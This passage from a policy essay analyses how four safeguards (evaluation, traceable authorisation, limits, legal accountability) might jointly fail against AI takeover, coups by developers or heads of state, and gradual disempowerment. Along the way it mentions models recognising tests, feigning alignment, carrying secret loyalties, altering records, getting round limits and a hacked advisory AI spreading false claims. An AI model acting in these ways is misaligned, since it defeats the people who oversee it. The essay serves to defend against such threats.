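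SB 53 also does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Avoiding a constitutional fight over national defence was reasonable, but this exception makes the state law weakest where an AI-enabled coup would be most dangerous.

### When the offender controls the courts

A leader who seizes the state may also control the people who are supposed to punish him. The threat of prison then depends on his plot failing:

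chance of punishment = chance that the plot fails × chance of conviction after it fails

If 80 per cent of failed plotters go to prison, a plotter with a 10 per cent chance of success faces a 72 per cent chance of prison. If AI raised his chance of success to 90 per cent, his chance of prison would fall to 8 per cent, and doubling the sentence would not make up for the fall.

Two cases fit this pattern. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former President Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup after he lost an election. The plot had failed, and he was out of office. General Augusto Pinochet, whose 1973 coup in Chile succeeded, ruled until 1990 and died in 2006 without being convicted.

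The law can do more while power is still divided. In December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The members were able to vote because the soldiers didn't use enough force to stop them, but armed robots that obeyed only the president might have kept every member out.

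To prevent military robots from being used to seize power, a legislature would have to act before the army bought them. It could forbid any one person to command them all, require inspectors to examine their training, and refuse to pay for systems that failed inspection. Inspectors could then have an illegal chain of command changed before the robots were deployed. Prosecutors might have no way to bring a case afterward, because the robots could be used to block access to the courts.

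These duties would achieve little if the president could dismiss the inspectors. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the office that protects federal whistleblowers and two of the FTC's commissioners, although laws restricted his power to do so. A president has less power over enforcers outside the federal government. He can't dismiss a state's attorney general or pardon a crime under state law, and he has no authority over the European Commission.

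The European Commission and state enforcers have valuable independence from the president, but limited powers. The Commission can keep a company's model off the European market but can't inspect the American army, and state laws mostly don't cover federal activity. A federal law could cover it, but if that law also ended state enforcement and left a president's appointees in charge, the US would lose its independent enforcers. The best protection would be a law that binds federal agencies, lets enforcers whom the president can't dismiss sue them, and gives those enforcers enough technical access to discover violations before the systems are in use.

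## Whether the safeguards work together

Even well-equipped enforcers will miss some violations, just as evaluators will miss some dangerous models. The argument for using all four safeguards is that each can catch what the others miss. Whether this works depends mostly on how often the safeguards fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of the four safeguards fails to stop a dangerous plan 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all four fail is:

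0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one case in 10,000

Now add a 5 per cent chance of an event that defeats all four at once, such as a president dismissing everyone who runs them. The chance of total failure becomes:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0001) = 0.0501, or about 5 per cent

Total failure is now about 500 times as likely. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate for AI safeguards. In this example, making the shared event less likely would help most. Halving its chance would halve the risk of total failure. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would leave that risk at about 5 per cent, and so would adding a fifth safeguard that the same event could defeat.

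Aircraft designers have faced this problem. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, leading to a crash that killed more than 100 people. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems for steering, but all three had lines through the tail, and the damage drained them all.

Safeguards can also fail together because one depends on another. A court may be unable to convict anyone without records of who gave an order. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and missing records always lead to an acquittal, records and courts fail together 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. All four safeguards then fail together once in 1,000 cases, even without any shared event.

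Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal whether they fail together, because each would appear to fail 10 per cent of the time either way. Forethought recommends stress-testing them as a system. That could expose some shared weaknesses, though no exercise can establish what a real president would do.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses shared by seven techniques for aligning AI systems. They considered seven conditions that might make the techniques fail, such as AI systems colluding or a sudden jump in capabilities. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training had nearly the same weaknesses. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from a weaker overseer. All three could fail if a model learned early to feign good behaviour, or if judging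 an answer was not much easier than producing one. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model drew a dangerous general lesson from its training.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on reasoning than on experiments. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer has a protection that fails 10 per cent of the time. If it adds a second that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only in cases where the first fails too, both will fail 5 per cent of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both will fail only 2 per cent of the time.

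### How protections failed together in 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks had several protections against losses on mortgages. Credit rating agencies judged how safe each investment was. Capital rules made banks keep enough money of their own to absorb losses. Insurers promised to cover some losses, and supervisors monitored the banks and the insurers.

Most of these protections relied on the same assumption, that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. Banks combined thousands of mortgages from different places into securities, and the rating agencies gave the safest slices their top rating because they expected few borrowers to default at the same time. When prices fell nationwide, many borrowers defaulted, and the agencies had to downgrade most of the mortgage securities they had given their top rating in 2006.

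The capital rules depended on those ratings. An American bank generally had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. A mistakenly high rating therefore understated the risk to investors and also reduced the capital a bank had to hold against losses.

The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of these securities. It also expected few defaults and had set aside little money. On 15 September 2008, the agencies cut AIG's own rating, which entitled its customers to demand billions of dollars in collateral. AIG could not pay, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

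The people who were supposed to spot the danger also depended on the companies they judged. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they issued, and AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got its funding from fees paid by the firms it oversaw.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes the 2008 financial crisis to fragmented supervision, inadequate capital requirements and a lack of system-wide oversight, each of which made the others worse. Citing the political economist Eric Helleiner, he adds that the reforms changed less than one might expect. The Financial Stability Board, for example, cannot enforce its decisions. The imbalances of power that had made the old system fragile also limited the reformers, so Rost wants institutions to build in resilience before a failure.

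AI safeguards could share an assumption in the same way. A regulator might certify a model, an insurer might cover it and a court might excuse its developer, all because of one evaluation that the model had detected was a test. The 2008 crisis may understate the danger, because nobody then was trying to make every protection fail, whereas someone plotting a coup would look for the shared weakness. The crisis also shows the value of a protection that does not share the others' weakness, since the Federal Reserve could still lend when private firms could not.

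### Events that could defeat several safeguards

A head of state who can dismiss the people running the safeguards may be able to defeat every safeguard. The US Supreme Court made such dismissals easier in June 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. It lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains.

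The court preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve's leaders on the same day. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* says it did so because of the Fed's unique role in setting monetary policy. A federal AI regulator would probably not qualify for this exception, so Congress may be unable to protect the regulator's head from dismissal. The president can now also replace the commissioners who oversee the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies.

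A chief executive has similar power inside a company. He can end an evaluator's contract, delete logs and lift limits on the company's models. But he can't dismiss a prosecutor, which is one reason a coup by a company is easier to resist while the state remains independent.

Safeguards could also fail together if they all depend on a single AI supplier. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, an army has not automated its forces, but most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system because it is better than its competitors. A few officers hack the system and have it tell everyone that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. An officer who asked his colleagues would find they had heard the same thing, which might seem to confirm it. Oversight of AI would have the same weakness if one developer's model did the work, reviewed the logs and helped the auditors.

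A government could use emergency powers to suspend every safeguard with a single declaration. It might skip an evaluation to save time, classify the records, override the limits and restrict access to the courts. Rost describes how the Roman Republic tried to contain this danger by appointing a dictator for no more than six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. But the limit worked only while others could enforce it, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

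Competitive pressure acts more slowly. A company that fears losing its lead may shorten its evaluations, give its agents wider permissions, keep fewer records and lobby against liability. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could use safer but less competitive techniques. Such projects might relieve the pressure, but a single government project would leave fewer people in control of advanced AI. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

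### Overseers who cannot understand what they oversee

Rost argues that government depends on those who check power understanding roughly as much as those who hold it. He gives the example of a central bank. Legislators can read its published minutes, question its leaders and help to replace them. If the minutes are hard to understand, the questioning can still work, because legislators and their economists can see for themselves whether inflation is on target.

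If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, these checks would weaken together. The overseers might be unable to follow its reasoning, distinguish a true answer from a persuasive one, or tell when it deserved a penalty. The system might also learn to influence the statistics they used to judge it. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings would help if its reasoning were hidden, but not if people could not understand it even after seeing it.

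This gap in capability could undermine all four safeguards. Evaluators might not know which abilities to test for, and investigators might be unable to interpret even complete records. People asked to approve an action might not foresee its effects, and a court might not be able to tell whether anyone was at fault. Simple limits would probably stay effective longest. A payment system can enforce a spending cap even if no one understands why an agent requested the money, as long as the agent can't get around the cap.

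Rost's argument is theoretical and concerns a single superintelligent system with an official role in government. He accepts that his conclusions might change if several systems with different goals checked one another. Overseers could also narrow the gap by using a different developer's AI.

### Whether powerful people could remove the safeguards

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to reduce the risk substantially, partly because some of them can't be removed by one party alone. For example, a government can't on its own rewrite the terms on which a developer supplies its AI.

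A limit in a contract may achieve little, because it protects people only while the government needs that supplier, as the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic showed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the department had set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all activities involving Anthropic. The appeals court found that the department had not followed procedures the law required before such an exclusion, but treated this as a harmless error.

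Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that because the department had acted under two laws, it needed to win under only one of them. Each extra legal route gives a government another chance to succeed, which is the opposite of adding a layer of protection. If courts mistakenly allow one abuse in ten, a government with two independent legal routes will succeed with at least one of them 19 per cent of the time.

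Forethought's other reasons are more persuasive. Removing a safeguard may hurt other powerful people, who will resist. For example, a legislature with its own access to advanced AI will not want to lose it. Safeguards that interfere little with work are also harder to attack. An executive can't easily claim that a security rule is holding back research if researchers barely notice it.

Visible barriers may also deter people who would seize power only if it looked easy. Forethought imagines a leader who first considers a coup when an AI without safeguards recommends it as the best way to achieve his aims and supplies a deniable plan. Without access to such a system, he might never attempt one. If four out of five potential plotters were opportunists of this kind, and the safeguards deterred all of them, attempts would fall by 80 per cent even if the safeguards never stopped a determined plotter.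 The true proportion is unknown, and Forethought makes no claim about how common power-seekers are.

Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to want protection from one another. This reason will weaken once one of them is clearly ahead, which favours agreeing on safeguards soon.

### Four safeguards against four threats

The table assumes that each safeguard is in place and that someone independent runs it.

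| Safeguard | AI takeover | Coup by a developer's leaders | Coup by a head of state | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Detects dangerous behaviour, unless the model recognises the test | Detects some secret loyalties, if evaluators can inspect training and internal use | Detects AI that puts his orders above the law, but can't stop him using it | Does nothing, because every model may pass |
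| Traceable authorisation | Detects unauthorised actions, if the AI can't alter the records | Deters, because the plotters need secrecy | Deters, if others can see the records and respond | Does nothing, because people authorise each step |
| Limits on high-impact actions | Prevents some harmful actions, if the AI can't get round the limits | Prevents misuse, if the leaders can't lift the limits alone | Prevents abuse, if he can't replace the people who must approve | Prevents only the transfer of decisions that rules reserve for people |
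| Legal accountability | Deters careless developers, but not the AI | Deters, while the state is independent of the company | Deters, if he expects to fail and face trial | Does nothing, if each step is legal |

The safeguards work together best against a developer's leaders. An audit might miss a model's secret loyalty, but limits could still block the model's actions, and prosecutors outside the company could use its records. Against a head of state, almost everything depends on people he can't dismiss or ignore, so four safeguards may provide little more protection than one.

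These safeguards do least about gradual disempowerment, which needs different protection. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives to AI and decisions that people can contest. For example, a tax office that automates its work could keep enough trained staff to run without AI and practise doing so every year. They warn that a backup may depend on the infrastructure it is meant to replace. The yearly exercise would expose this if staff could not open a taxpayer's file without the AI.

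### Whether the safeguards concentrate power themselves

A safeguard strong enough to stop a president or a large company gives considerable power to whoever operates it. This is a serious objection to some designs, including requiring developers to obtain a licence. Suppose a licence costs a developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and legal advice. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Exempting companies below a threshold, as California does with its $500 million revenue test, would protect the smaller company. It would still pay the full cost once it grew past the threshold, but that would then be only 4 per cent of its revenue.

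An evaluator with a veto could block a developer it disliked or approve one that had bribed it. Officials who control access to advanced AI could favour their allies. They could also use a security law against a critic, as the California court found the government had done to Anthropic.

Several evaluators would make such abuses harder, especially if developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. An agency could assign evaluators by lot and require two of three to agree before blocking a model. Published rules would help a rejected developer show that a competitor was treated better.

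The developer would also need somewhere to appeal, and Rost's account of the European Union suggests that a right to object is not enough. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something countries should decide for themselves. If they cast a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it can still decide to keep it. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments did not support it politically. An appeal body for AI decisions would therefore need the power to overturn them. It would also need a deadline, because a long delay could ruin a small company.

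Expiry dates would require anyone who wants to keep a power to justify it again. Rost includes regular reauthorisation among the conditions for giving an AI system any public authority, and the same condition could apply to a human regulator. But legislatures can renew powers out of habit. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's argument that emergency powers increasingly became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would make routine extensions harder.

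Separating powers would mean that one body writes the rules, another tests the models and a third hears appeals. Three federal agencies would provide little separation if the president could dismiss all their heads, so dividing the work among Congress, the courts and the states would be safer, though slower. For urgent cases, an evaluator could be allowed to delay a dangerous model for 30 days on its own, but need a court's approval for a longer delay.
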